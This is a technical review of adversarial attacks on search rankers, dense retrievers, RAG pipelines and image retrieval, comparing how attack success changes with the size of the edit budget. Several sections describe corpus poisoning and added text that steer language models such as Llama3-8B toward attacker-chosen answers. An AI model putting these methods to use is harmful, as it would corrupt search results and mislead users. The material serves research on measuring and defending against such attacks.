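PRADA's curve should rise because the attack tries to replace a document's words in order of importance and rejects any replacement that doesn't improve the rank. With a limit of 20, it tries the ten most important words and then ten more. If it tried the same synonyms for the first ten words under limits of 10 and 20, the higher limit could never give a worse result. But PRADA calculates the directions for all the permitted words together, so the synonyms may differ and a few documents could do worse under the higher limit. The sweep therefore measures how quickly successes accumulate as PRADA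 tries more words. It provides little evidence about attacks that must use their whole budget, whose curves can fall for the reasons given earlier.

### A sweep from one to five words

In *One word at a time*, Raval and Verma (2020) tried to push relevant passages down the ranking by changing one, three or five words, and they list results for each budget. They attacked DRMM, Duet and KNRM, three neural rankers that do not use BERT. Each query had a list of 50 passages, five of them relevant.

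The attack finds its edits by differential evolution, a search method that starts with a set of candidate edits, mixes them to make new ones and keeps the best. The attacker needs the model's scores but not its parameters. Raval and Verma used 500 candidates and 100 rounds at every budget, or about 50,000 scored versions per passage. Because the amount of search stayed the same, extra attempts can't explain the larger effects at higher budgets.

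The table gives the average number of non-relevant MS MARCO passages that overtook a relevant one after the attack. In the "penalised" rows, the attack's objective penalises replacing a word with one whose vector is far from the original word's.

| Ranker | Replacements | 1 word | 3 words | 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNRM | Free | 11.5 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| KNRM | Penalised | 6.2 | 9.5 | 11.2 |
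| Duet | Free | 8.1 | 13.0 | 14.6 |
| Duet | Penalised | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| DRMM | Free | 0.9 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| DRMM | Penalised | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In every row, the damage grows as more words are replaced. With free replacements, the first word does more than half of the five-word damage to KNRM and Duet. Against KNRM, the first word lets 11.5 non-relevant passages overtake the altered one, the next two words add about 3.5 each, and the last two add about 1.4 each. The length of the list doesn't explain this decline, since the five-word total of 21.4 is less than half of the 45 non-relevant passages. Against DRMM, each free replacement after the first adds about 1.5 passages. With penalised replacements against Duet, the first word accounts for only about a quarter of the five-word effect.

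The success rate would not have shown any of this. With free replacements, one-word edits lowered the rank of every relevant passage on all three rankers, so a success rate that counts any fall in rank would stay at 100% from one word onwards. Over the same range, the number of passages that overtook the relevant one almost doubled for KNRM and rose sevenfold for DRMM.

The restrictions on each replacement sometimes mattered more than the number of replacements. Against Duet, five penalised replacements did much less damage than one free replacement. Some of the free edits also made the passages less relevant. Against DRMM, the free attack changed query terms in 65% of the MS MARCO passages, and a passage that loses a query term may deserve a lower rank. When Raval and Verma penalised only changes to query terms, the effect of five replacements on DRMM fell from 6.8 passages to 2.1. On KNRM,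 where the free attack changed query terms in only 2% of passages, the effect fell from 21.4 to 20.3.

### One word from the query

In their one-word study, published in January 2026, Karmakar and colleagues tried to move passages up the rankings. They used 43 queries from the 2019 Deep Learning Track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, and 54 from the 2020 track. For each query, BM25 retrieved 100 MS MARCO passages, and either a BERT re-ranker or monoT5, which is based on the T5 language model, sorted them.

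The attack first chooses a word that represents the query. It averages the vectors of the query's words and takes the vocabulary word whose vector is closest to that average, which the paper calls the query center. Karmakar and colleagues then tried three ways of putting this word into a passage:

- inserting it at the beginning
- substituting it for the most similar word in the passage
- inserting it at one of the 20 positions where the model's gradients are largest, after trying all 20 and keeping the version with the highest score

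Against BERT on the 2019 queries, the three methods raised 56.6%, 38.1% and 91.0% of passages, respectively. The first and third methods insert the same word, so the 34-point difference between them comes entirely from where they put it. To choose the position, the third method needs the model's gradients and 20 trial versions. Against monoT5, the first method raised 57.5% of passages and the third raised 65.2%, a much smaller benefit.

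The next table compares the gradient-guided version with the white-box version of PRADA that Karmakar and colleagues ran. "Places" is the average rise in rank, and "changed" is the perturbation percentage, which they count in tokens.

| Re-ranker and queries | One-word success | PRADA success | One-word places | PRADA places | One-word changed | PRADA changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | 91.0% | 96.7% | 13.0 | 17.8 | 1.49% | 12.30% |
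| BERT, 2020 | 87.1% | 97.7% | 9.5 | 20.1 | 1.45% | 13.83% |
| monoT5, 2019 | 65.2% | 69.8% | 11.8 | 11.6 | 1.15% | 9.70% |
| monoT5, 2020 | 59.5% | 59.6% | 8.0 | 7.4 | 1.10% | 3.55% |

On monoT5 with the 2019 queries, a one-word change raised passages as many places as PRADA did by changing more than eight times as much of the passage. PRADA succeeded 4.6 percentage points more often, but with only 43 queries a gap of that size could be chance, since attacks on passages for the same query tend to succeed or fail together. On BERT, PRADA's additional changes came with clearly larger rises than the one-word change, more than twice as many places on the 2020 queries.

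The two attacks in the monoT5 rows make different kinds of edit, so their results are not evidence that the size of an edit hardly matters. One attack adds a word chosen to match the query, while the other may only replace existing words with synonyms, which need not relate to the query. Re-rankers respond strongly to query words, as the 99.5% success of repeated query terms on passages suggests. The table therefore shows that adding one well-chosen word can be as effective as substituting several synonyms, at least on monoT5. To measure the effect of the budget, a study would have to make the same kind of edit at each size, for example by inserting one, two and five query-related words. Karmakar and colleagues leave such multi-word attacks to future work.

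The paper also doesn't give the word limit it set for PRADA, so the last two columns compare the changes made, not the budgets. In addition, PRADA's success rate may depend only on its first synonym swap. If the white-box version kept the original rule for accepting edits, each success began with a single synonym that raised the passage's rank by itself, and the remaining changes raised the rank further without adding successes. The success columns would then compare the best of 20 positions for one query-related word with the best of many possible synonym swaps.

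### Success by starting rank

Both PRADA and the one-word attack are less effective near the top and bottom of the ranked list. On MS MARCO documents, PRADA succeeded for 84.5% of targets ranked 11 to 20 and 87.5% of those ranked 91 to 100. Wu and colleagues found the second figure surprising because documents further down were otherwise easier to promote. They suggest that the lowest documents may be too irrelevant for synonyms to help.

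Each of the nine bands contributes the same number of documents, so the overall success rate of 96.7% implies that PRADA promoted about 99.8% of the targets in the seven middle bands (places 21 to 90). If some of these documents were easier to promote than others, the success rate was too close to 100% to show it.

The one-word attacks fail more often, so their success rate can vary within the middle of the list. It peaks at around places 40 to 80, which Karmakar and colleagues call a "Goldilocks zone". Karmakar and colleagues used passages while Wu and colleagues used documents, which may also explain some of the difference between the two patterns. Even so, an evaluator looking for the most vulnerable part of a ranking should include a budget small enough that many attacks fail.

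Passages in the middle of the list can be vulnerable without reaching the first page. A rise of 13 places, the average for one-word edits against BERT on the 2019 queries, would take a passage from place 60 to 47. Karmakar and colleagues argue that such moves still matter in search systems with several stages, where each stage passes on only its best candidates. A user who reads ten results won't see a passage that moves from place 55 to 45, but the passage will now reach the next stage if the top 50 are passed on.

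The choice of targets can therefore change a success rate as much as the choice of budget can. Wu and colleagues drew target documents evenly from ranks 11 to 100. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* uses documents whose average rank across a group of related queries is between 95 and 100, and tries to raise each document for as many of those queries as possible. A success rate from one design can't serve as a baseline for the other, even at the same word limit.

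### Six attacks with 25 words each

Liu and colleagues compared RL-MARA, which combines replacements of words, phrases and whole sentences, with other attacks at the same 25-word limit on 1,000 MS MARCO queries. They call their targets from places 30 to 60 "easy" and those from the bottom five places "hard". Against the BERT re-ranker, they reported these results:

| Attack | Easy: raised | Easy: top 10 | Easy: top 5 | Hard: raised | Hard: top 10 | Hard: top 5 |
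|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replacement (PLAT) | 93.6% | 63.1% | 15.6% | 72.1% | 8.5% | 1.1% |
| Synonyms (PRADA) | 98.3% | 69.3% | 18.3% | 78.9% | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| Trigger sentence (PAT) | 100% | 78.1% | 23.8% | 82.3% | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| Query terms | 100% | 84.3% | 26.9% | 89.5% | 23.6% | 5.9% |
| Inserted sentence (IDEM) | 100% | 85.6% | 26.8% | 90.2% | 25.8% | 7.2% |
| RL-MARA | 100% | 90.2% | 30.2% | 98.9% | 36.9% | 9.9% |

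On easy targets, four of the six attacks reach 100% success, so the success rate doesn't distinguish them, and a budget of 50 words couldn't raise it. The top-five rate still differs between the trigger sentences (23.8%) and RL-MARA (30.2%), and a stronger attack could score much higher. On hard targets, success rates range from 72.1% to 98.9%, but every attack moves fewer than one document in ten into the top five.

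The budget is the same throughout this experiment, so the saturation comes from the measure. The table does not show how the top-five rate would change with 10 words or 100. An evaluator who varied the budget on these easy targets and counted any rise as success would see a flat curve from 25 words upwards for most of the attacks, and might wrongly conclude that more words gave the attacker no advantage.

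PRADA was tested in both this study and the original one, so the two word limits can be roughly compared. With 50 words, it promoted about 99.8% of documents from the middle of the list, and with 25 it promoted 98.3% of the easy targets. The difference is larger near the bottom of the list, where it promoted 87.5% with 50 words and 78.9% with 25. This is consistent with a larger budget helping most where success is still well below 100%. But the evidence is weak because the studies used different queries and trained their own target models, and the later study drew its low-ranked targets only from ranks 96 to 100.

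Liu and colleagues also tested different ways of choosing edits within the same 25-word limit. A version of RL-MARA that used only one kind of edit in each document raised 88.7% of the hard targets. One that had to use all three kinds raised 93.5%, and one that attacked the positions where the model seemed most vulnerable raised 94.6%. The full version, which uses reinforcement learning to choose each edit in light of earlier ones, raised 98.9%. The top-ten rate was 23.9% for the first version and 36.9% for the full one.

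RL-MARA's training rewards natural-sounding edits. Liu and colleagues varied the weight of this reward while keeping the limit at 25 words. As they lowered the weight, the attack's effectiveness rose and then levelled off. They took this to mean that the naturalness reward no longer dominated the choice of edits. Allowing less natural edits can therefore make an attack more effective without raising the word limit.

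### Dividing a budget by rank gap

*Attack-in-the-Chain* has the same 25-word limit but spreads it over five rounds. In each round, a large language model picks up to five higher-ranked documents, called anchors, and uses each one to write a separate version of the target. The attack submits all the versions to the ranker and continues with the one that ranks best, making 25 rank checks in total. PRADA averaged 218 queries to the ranker in the same comparison, so it received much more feedback with the same word budget.

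The exact rule for a step towards an anchor is:

words = (current rank − anchor's rank) / starting rank × total budget.

Suppose a document starts at rank 100 with a budget of 25 words. A step towards an anchor at rank 60 gets (100 − 60)/100 × 25 = 10 words. If the document reaches rank 60, a step towards rank 20 gets another 10, and a final step from rank 20 to rank 4 gets 4, for a total of 24 words. Early steps get larger edits than later ones because they cover more ranks.

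The formula keeps the total within the budget only if the document reaches or passes each anchor. If the first ten words move the document only to rank 80, the step towards rank 20 gets 15 words and uses up the budget. If the document falls short again, say at rank 40, the formula assigns nine more words for a step to rank 4, for a total of 34. The paper states that the total stays within the budget but doesn't explain what happens in this case. It also gives no perturbation percentage, so readers can't check how closely the language model followed the assigned word counts.

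To test the rule, the researchers built a version that makes edits of equal size in every round. With GPT-3.5 writing the edits, the proportional rule moved 39.1% of the hard targets into BERT's top ten, compared with 32.5% for equal edits. On easy targets the rates were almost the same, 94.9% and 94.5%. The choice of anchors had a larger effect. When the attack always used the current top five documents as anchors, only 23.0% of the hard targets reached the top ten, possibly because these anchors are so far away that the formula uses nearly the whole budget in the first round, leaving little for later corrections.

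The study also reports that hard targets rose by an average of 91.2 places under the proportional rule and 84.3 with equal edits. The 91.2 average conflicts with the top-ten rate. Hard targets start at ranks 96 to 100, so that rise would leave them at rank 6.8 on average. But 60.9% of them finished outside the top ten, and even if those all stopped at rank 11 and the rest reached rank 1, the average would still be 7.1.

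RL-MARA's results for easy targets have a similar problem. If the targets' starting ranks are spread evenly from 30 to 60, the reported average rise of 42.2 places gives an average final rank of 2.8. But 69.8% of them finished outside the top five, so the average final rank can't be better than 4.5. Either some of these figures are wrong or they were calculated in a way the papers don't describe. The average rises are therefore poor evidence of how much a 25-word budget can achieve. The comparison between proportional and equal edits doesn't depend on them, because the top-ten rate also favours the proportional rule.

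### Re-rankers based on large language models

Both 25-word studies attack a model called RankLLM. Despite its name, RankLLM is a DeBERTa model, a relative of BERT, trained to imitate ChatGPT's rankings. It was somewhat harder to attack than the BERT re-ranker. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, PRADA raised 68.9% of RankLLM's hard targets, compared with 78.9% of BERT's, and RL-MARA raised 95.6%, compared with 98.9%. These results do not cover direct attacks on language models, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work.

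Three attacks have since targeted such re-rankers directly, all by adding text to an item. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) builds a short text token by token, weighing its effect on the ranking against its readability, and reports that the text also works on models other than the one used to write it. *StealthRank* (2025) inserts optimised text into product or document descriptions, and Bigdeli and colleagues included language-model re-rankers among the targets of their inserted sentences. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gradually raised a word budget against such a re-ranker, though one may exist.

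The curves for BERT-based re-rankers may not predict the results of such an experiment well. A cross-encoder scores each document separately, so editing one document leaves the other documents' scores unchanged. In the search system that *StealthRank* attacks, the language model receives the query and all the retrieved documents together. Editing one document could therefore also change how the model orders the others, and a document might move up or down for reasons other than its own relevance to the query.

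## Experiments that add tokens, sentences or passages

An attacker who adds text instead of replacing it can make the addition longer or publish more passages. In most experiments that vary length, success levels off after a few tokens, or after a few dozen when the attacker also wants to change a language model's answer. Publishing more passages usually increases success further, although fewer experiments vary the number of passages.

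Many of these experiments attack retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds passages for a question and a language model uses them to write an answer. Some researchers count an attack as successful when the retriever returns the attacker's text, and others count it only when the answer changes.

### Longer suffixes that hide a document

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, tried to hide relevant documents from seven dense retrievers based on large language models. They used four collections from BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries take some reasoning to match to relevant documents. Each collection has between 50,000 and 62,000 documents and just over 100 queries. The attacker could edit a document but knew neither the users' queries nor the retriever, so they ran the attack on a surrogate model, with queries that a language model had invented for each document.

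By default, the attack added ten tokens to the end of every relevant document. The table shows the share of relevant documents that each retriever returned in its top 50, averaged over the four collections.

| Retriever | Before the attack | With ten added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 37.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% |
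| Embedding-Gemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% |

Li and colleagues then tested longer suffixes on the Qwen1.5, Jina and Gemma retrievers and were surprised that the damage changed only slightly. Qwen1.5 still returned 37.5% of the relevant documents after the ten-token attack, so there were more left to hide. This plateau therefore differs from one where success has already reached 100%.

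Poor transfer from the surrogate is one possible cause. The researchers tested, on the target retrievers, suffixes that had not raised a document's similarity to the query on the surrogate. Similarity on the targets fell or stayed the same in 59% to 80% of cases, depending on the collection, but it fell by at least 0.05 in at most 7.6%. Longer suffixes may have kept lowering similarity on the surrogate without much effect on the targets.

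The number of invented queries had a more consistent effect than the number of tokens. Increasing it from 5 to 10 strengthened the attack on every retriever and collection tested, but going from 10 to 15 weakened some attacks. The content of the added text could also reverse the result. For comparison, Li and colleagues asked a language model to write tokens that would push each document down for a known query. The documents tended to rise instead, and Qwen1.5's top-50 rate went from 44.2% to 49.4%. The researchers suggest that language models tend to write text related to the query even when told to do the opposite.

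All these results concern demotion, and the curve for promotion could have a different shape. The same attack, reversed to promote an irrelevant document, almost never moved it into the top 50.

### Longer suffixes on a query

*DeRAG* adds tokens to the user's query, not to a document. The attacker chooses a wrong document and looks for a suffix that makes the retriever rank that document highly. This attack requires some way to alter what the user submits. The study sampled 1,000 documents and 100 queries from each of four datasets. Its dense retriever was BERT-base, a general-purpose model that its makers did not train for search.

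The attack uses differential evolution, the search method that Raval and Verma used to replace words, and it lengthens the suffix one token at a time. On MS MARCO, a version with early stopping put the wrong document first for 50% of queries with a limit of two tokens. A version without early stopping did so for 36% with two tokens and about 51% with five. The early-stopping version put the wrong document in the top ten for 97% of queries with two tokens and more than 99% with three, so further tokens could hardly help. These success rates are cumulative, so they can't fall as the token limit rises.

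Early stopping ends the search at one length when it succeeds or stalls. This may leave more iterations for the next length or start that search from a different suffix, but it doesn't by itself make the search stronger. Chance could also explain part of the 14-percentage-point gap, which is only about two standard errors with 100 queries in each group.

The study also tested attacks that always use five tokens. The table gives the share of queries for which each attack put the wrong document first. GGPP is a white-box attack that follows the retriever's gradients.

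| Dataset | One token at a time, with early stopping | Always five tokens | GGPP, five tokens | Random, five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 19.8% | 10.4% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| FiQA | 12.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| FEVER | 18.5% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| MS MARCO | 57.0% | 66.0% | 83.0% | 34.0% |

On the first three datasets, the attack that gradually lengthened its suffix did better than the one that always used five tokens, even though its suffixes averaged fewer than three tokens. But it also ran for more than twice as many iterations, so the comparison doesn't show that shorter suffixes are more effective.

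In the MS MARCO row, GGPP reached 83% with the same five tokens, which shows that the plateau near 51% comes from the attack, not from the retriever. The documents in this sample were also unusually easy to promote. Random tokens put the wrong document first for 34% of queries, compared with at most 1.1% on the other datasets. *DeRAG* suggests that the small, repetitive MS MARCO sample made attacks easier.

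Trying both suffixes and prefixes succeeded on more queries than trying either alone. On FiQA, suffixes of up to five tokens put the wrong document first for 31 of 100 queries, prefixes also did so for 31, and at least one of the two worked for 45. The corresponding figures were 26, 30 and 41 on SciFact, and 29, 31 and 36 on FEVER. Some of this gain could come from running two searches instead of one.

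### Added sentences of similar length

*EMPRA* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks that add a short text to MS MARCO passages. The main target was a cross-encoder, and the attacked passages were those ranked 996 to 1,000 for each of 1,000 queries. PAT, IDEM and Brittle-BERT (the attack from *BERT Rankers are Brittle*) had a maximum length of 12. The paper's own attack, also called EMPRA, adds one sentence that blends the passage's content with that of the query or the top-ranked result.

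Each attack used another ranking model to choose its text. The researchers trained this model on the target's rankings in one test and on a different dataset in the other. The table shows the share of passages that reached the top ten.

| Attack | Model trained on the target's rankings | Model trained on other data |
|---|---|---|
| PAT | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| IDEM | 54.3% | 29.1% |
| Brittle-BERT | 61.5% | 17.7% |
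| EMPRA | 64.9% | 35.1% |

Under the same length limit, attack success ranged from 6.2% to 61.5%. Changing the attacker's ranking model cut Brittle-BERT's success by more than two-thirds without changing the length of its text. Copying the query to the start of the passage, which needs no ranking model, put 47.8% of the passages in the top ten.

EMPRA may lead partly because its sentences are longer. In the paper's worked example, EMPRA's sentence has 21 words and IDEM's has eight. The study didn't vary the length of EMPRA's sentences, so its results don't separate the effect of extra words from that of better content. However, Bigdeli and colleagues report that IDEM's developers saw almost the same performance with sentences longer than 12 words.

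Position also mattered. The copied query worked best at the start of the passage, and *BERT Rankers are Brittle* also found that BERT-based rankers rely heavily on the beginning of a document. But when Li and colleagues tried to hide documents from the Gemma retriever, tokens at the beginning or end did far more damage than tokens in the middle. They attribute this to the greater attention that such models give to both ends of a text.

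### Adding a whole document

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger addition in *SentAttack*. Their attack appends a whole document about the query's subject to the target document, then replaces words in the combined text with synonyms. They tested it on a dense retriever, attacking 30 documents for each of 300 queries. They also tested the appended document and the synonym replacement separately. The table shows the share of MS MARCO documents that reached the top ten.

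| Attack | Starting in places 101–200 | Starting in places 201–1,000 | Starting below place 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended document only | 27.4% | 15.8% | 4.5% |
| Synonyms only | 47.2% | 32.8% | 15.6% |
| Both | 55.4% | 51.9% | 34.9% |

Appending a relevant document alone was less effective than replacing some of the original words, even though it added far more text. Combining the two edits worked much better than either alone. For the lowest-ranked documents, the combined attack's success rate was higher than the sum of the two separate attacks' success rates.

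Truncation may explain part of the weak result for appended documents, since the average MS MARCO document is longer than a 512-token input limit. But it can't explain the results for MS MARCO passages, which are short enough for a second passage to fit. Among passages initially ranked below 10,000, appending another passage brought only 2.2% into the top 100, compared with 12.1% for synonyms and 31.2% for the two combined.

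Wei and colleagues also varied how many documents the attack could choose from when appending text. On a mix of easy and hard passages, the success rate for reaching the top 1,000 rose from 60.6% with three choices to 69.4% with six. Increasing the number to ten added less than 4.5 percentage points. Each candidate still contained only one appended passage, so these gains reflect more attempts rather than more text.

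The limit on synonyms had a larger effect. Lowering the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.90 to 0.80 raised success from 38.4% to 64.7%. An evaluator who reported only the length of the appended text would miss this difference.

### Why added text stops helping

To get a single vector for a text, a dense retriever has to combine the vectors of its tokens, a step called pooling. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose that a document has L tokens, whose average match with the query is s₀, and the attacker adds m tokens, whose average match is s₁. The new score is

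s = (L × s₀ + m × s₁) / (L + m).

Suppose a 58-token passage scores 0.2 and needs 0.7 to enter the top results, and the added text would score 0.8 by itself. The attacker then gets the following outcomes.

| Added tokens | Share of the combined text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.29 |
| 20 | 26% | 0.35 |
| 40 | 41% | 0.44 |
| 58 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 290 | 83% | 0.70 |

Each additional token helps slightly less than the one before, and the score cannot exceed 0.8. The row with 58 added tokens resembles the passage experiment in *SentAttack*. The added text would easily reach the top results on its own, but appending it to an irrelevant passage of the same length leaves the score well below 0.7.

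In real retrievers, tokens affect one another inside the network, so a few carefully chosen tokens can have more influence than their share of the text suggests. Averaging also predicts steady gains from 10 to 20 tokens, which doesn't match the almost flat curve that Li and colleagues found. Some retrievers use only the vector at the last token. With these retrievers, a suffix controls that position whether it has 10 tokens or 20, so the extra tokens could help much less.

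RAG systems add another limit because they usually divide documents into chunks and index each one separately. A chunk boundary can split the attacker's text, and the retriever may then return only part of it. Larger chunks make a split less likely but mix the added text with more of the original document. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked a system with chunks of 128 tokens. Confundo became slightly less successful as the chunks grew, while some attacks with longer texts became more successful.

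On questions about Harry Potter, Confundo's texts averaged 31 words and made the language model Llama3-8B give the attacker's chosen answer to 88% of questions. AuthChain, the next-best attack, averaged 115 words and succeeded on 54%. At the paper's rate of about 32 words per 40 tokens, 115 words is roughly 143 tokens, too many for one chunk. The attacks also differ in ways other than length. For example, Confundo's training splits its texts at random and rewards those that still work afterwards.

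### Retrieved text and changed answers

Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the system gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Their success rate levelled off when the limit on added text reached 40 tokens, which became their default. At this length, the retriever returned the added text for every question, so more tokens couldn't have improved retrieval. In the 12% of attacks that failed, the language model read the added text but gave a different answer.

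Their tests of incomplete versions of Confundo show how far the two kinds of success can diverge. All versions had the same 40-token limit.

| Version | Text retrieved | Answer changed, Qwen3-8B | Answer changed, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Without training for document processing | 91% | 62% | 59% |
| Without the reward for retrieval | 66% | 53% | 61% |
| Without the reward for changing the answer | 5% | 9% | 6% |

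With Llama3-8B, the second and third versions changed almost the same share of answers, although their retrieval rates differ by 25 percentage points. The last row is surprising because a version trained mainly for retrieval should still have appeared in the results. It suggests that the rewards interact during training, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes on its own.

The attacker's goal also affects the result at a given length. Under the same 40-token limit, Qwen3-8B gave negative answers to 60% of questions about controversial subjects, up from 6% without the attack. When the goal was to make the model invent facts, the rate rose from 6% to 98%. A length at which success levels off for one goal may therefore be too short or unnecessarily long for another.

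*DeRAG* measured how much five-token query suffixes damaged answers. The attack brought an irrelevant passage into the top ten for 99.8% of 500 NQ-Open questions, but the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell only from 78.2% to 66.6%. On SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, the attack brought an irrelevant passage into the top ten for 53.4% of questions, and exact matches fell from 32.2% to 23.6%.

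On SQuAD, answers were less accurate when the irrelevant passage ranked higher. Exact matches fell to 5.3% when it ranked first and to 16.2% when it ranked second to tenth. The two groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from question difficulty. This attack also aimed only to make the answer wrong, whereas Confundo had to produce a particular answer.

A re-ranker can also undo a retrieval success before a language model reads the documents. When Wei and colleagues re-ranked their retrieved documents, only 40.1% of those that had started in places 101 to 200 ended up in the top half of a list of 100, as did 13.4% of those that had started below place 1,000.

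### More passages in the collection

In corpus poisoning, the attacker publishes new passages without changing existing documents. MIRAGE, a 2025 attack on RAG, succeeded 78.3% of the time with one added document and 90.2% with five. The four extra documents cut the failure rate by more than half.

The gain is large, but smaller than it would be if the documents failed independently. If they did, and one effective document were enough, all five would fail only about 0.05% of the time. The higher observed rate suggests that documents written for the same question tend to fail together, perhaps because the language model can already answer the question without them or because the documents resemble one another.

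More passages can't add much when a single passage nearly always works. On some datasets, InceptionRAG, an attack from 2026, came close to its maximum success rate with one injection. Confundo gained little when Hu and colleagues inserted several texts into the same document instead of one, as one would expect when the retriever already returns the first text for every question.

The attacker's access also affects these curves. A 2026 study of corpus poisoning against LLM-based dense retrievers found that success depended strongly on how much of the retriever the attacker could see. A white-box result for five passages therefore may not indicate how many passages a black-box attacker would need. Wei and colleagues found a much smaller difference when they edited existing documents. On a mix of easy and hard targets, they moved 35.2% of documents into the top ten in the black-box setting and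 38.8% in the white-box setting.

Adding passages usually helps an attacker even when adding tokens to an existing passage doesn't, because the retriever gives each passage its own vector. In the earlier example, adding 58 well-matched tokens to an irrelevant passage raised its score from 0.2 to only 0.5. If the attacker publishes the same tokens as a new passage, that passage scores 0.8 and enters the top results. A second new passage doesn't change the first one's score and can push it down by at most one place. It also gives the attacker another chance to match a differently worded question.

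Adding more passages can influence the answer even when the first one already reaches the language model. If a system retrieves five passages, one from the attacker competes with four others, while five from the attacker can fill every place, leaving no room for a sixth on that question. Hu and colleagues attacked a system that retrieved only three chunks, so a fourth successful text could not have reached the language model alongside the other three.

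Chunking blurs the distinction between lengthening a document and adding passages. If several texts added to one long document end up in separate chunks, each chunk has its own vector, and the retriever treats the texts much like separate passages. If they end up in the same chunk, a single vector has to represent all of them along with the rest of the chunk's text. The same 200 added tokens can therefore act as one long addition in one system and as five short passages in another.

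## Experiments on image ranking

The effect of the budget is easier to isolate with images than with text. A pixel limit treats every pixel alike, so researchers can rerun the same attack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and so on without also deciding which words to replace or where to insert a sentence. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 1/255 is the smallest change an attacker can save, although the limit can in theory take any value.

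The same limit permits more total change in larger images. A 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 values and a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528, so the largest permitted change, measured by Euclidean length, is about 14 times larger for the colour image. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is one reason their attacks worked better on colour photographs than on small greyscale pictures.

### Moving one image up or down

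Zhou and colleagues first published their candidate and query attacks in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), whose tables cover more budgets than those in the extended 2021 version. The 2020 paper gives ranks as percentages of the list, from 0% at the top to 100% at the bottom. Images to be promoted started at random places, 50% on average, and images to be demoted started near the top. The table shows where the images ranked after white-box candidate attacks for a single query. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

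| Budget | Digits, promoted | Digits, demoted | Clothing, promoted | Clothing, demoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.1% | 50% | 1.9% |
| 0.01 (2.6/255) | 44.6% | 3.4% | 36.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.03 (7.7/255) | 33.4% | 6.3% | 19.7% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 (25.5/255) | 12.7% | 15.4% | 3.7% | 87.2% |
| 0.3 (76.5/255) | 2.1% | 93.9% | 1.3% | 100% |

The attacks improve with each increase in budget, but the large jumps come at different budgets. Demotion of clothing jumps between 0.03 and 0.1, and demotion of digits between 0.1 and 0.3. On Stanford Online Products, a collection of eBay photographs, the attacks were already close to their maximum effect at 0.01, the smallest budget tested. They moved images from near the top of the ranking to 99.7% of the way down, and from random positions to the top (0.0%). A set of budgets that suits one collection can therefore miss the whole transition on another.

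The curve can also differ between models with the same architecture. In the 2021 version, a ResNet-18 newly trained on the same product photographs was harder to attack than the 2020 one. With a budget of 2/255, slightly below 0.01, the attack demoted images only to 55.7%, while with 8/255 it demoted them to 99.3%.

Promoting one image for several queries at once is harder. With ten random queries, the clothing images reached an average of 22.7% at a budget of 0.1 and 21.5% at 0.3. This plateau may occur because an image's vector can't be close to two queries that are far apart. The search may also contribute, because at 0.3 the attack takes 30 steps of 0.01, so a pixel reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

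Query attacks were sometimes less effective with a larger budget. On photographs of cars, an attack meant to demote one top result pushed it to 10.0% at 2/255 but only to 3.8% at 8/255. The attack is also designed to keep five other top results in place, with a penalty that grows exponentially as they fall in the ranking. Zhou and colleagues explain that a large budget makes it easier to disturb these results, after which the optimiser stops demoting the target and tries to restore them. Without the penalty, the attack at 8/255 demoted the target to 99.6%. The protected results were no better preserved at 8/255 than at 2/255, so the weaker demotion had no benefit, and a better search would have kept the smaller change.

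### Models trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, can increase the budget an attack needs to have the same effect. With the 2020 defence, attacks with a budget of 0.01 demoted product photographs to 66.4% instead of 99.7%, but attacks with a budget of 0.06 still demoted them to 97.3%. The stronger 2021 defence limited demotion to 10.5% at a budget of 8/255, compared with 99.3% for the undefended model. On unaltered images, however, it lowered recall at 1, the share of queries whose first result is correct, from 62.9% to 47.5%.

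Later defences start from large pretrained models. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), two undefended models had retrieval precision close to zero under attack. Adversarially trained versions had much higher precision under attack and lost only a little accuracy on unaltered images.

Undefended models remain easy to attack. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026) attacked two models that locate a photograph by finding similar images with known locations. With a perturbation budget of 1/255, neither model's recall at 1 exceeded 0.2% on any of four benchmarks.

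They then compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method, which also keeps each attacked image's vector close to the original model's vector for the clean image. On the test sets, the two defences had about the same recall under attack at 2/255, but ordinary adversarial training was 6 to 9 percentage points ahead at 4/255. It was also about ten points less accurate on unaltered images at any budget. An evaluator who tested only 2/255 would probably prefer the new method, while one who cared mainly about 4/255 might prefer ordinary adversarial training.

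Kira and colleagues also tried to keep the attack from failing for technical reasons. A common ranking loss is zero whenever the correct image leads by a safe margin, so it gives the attack no gradient on the most secure queries. They instead optimised the raw difference in distances, kept the best perturbation found during each run, and counted successes by ranking the full database. Stronger optimisers didn't overturn their results.

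### Putting chosen products in a chosen order

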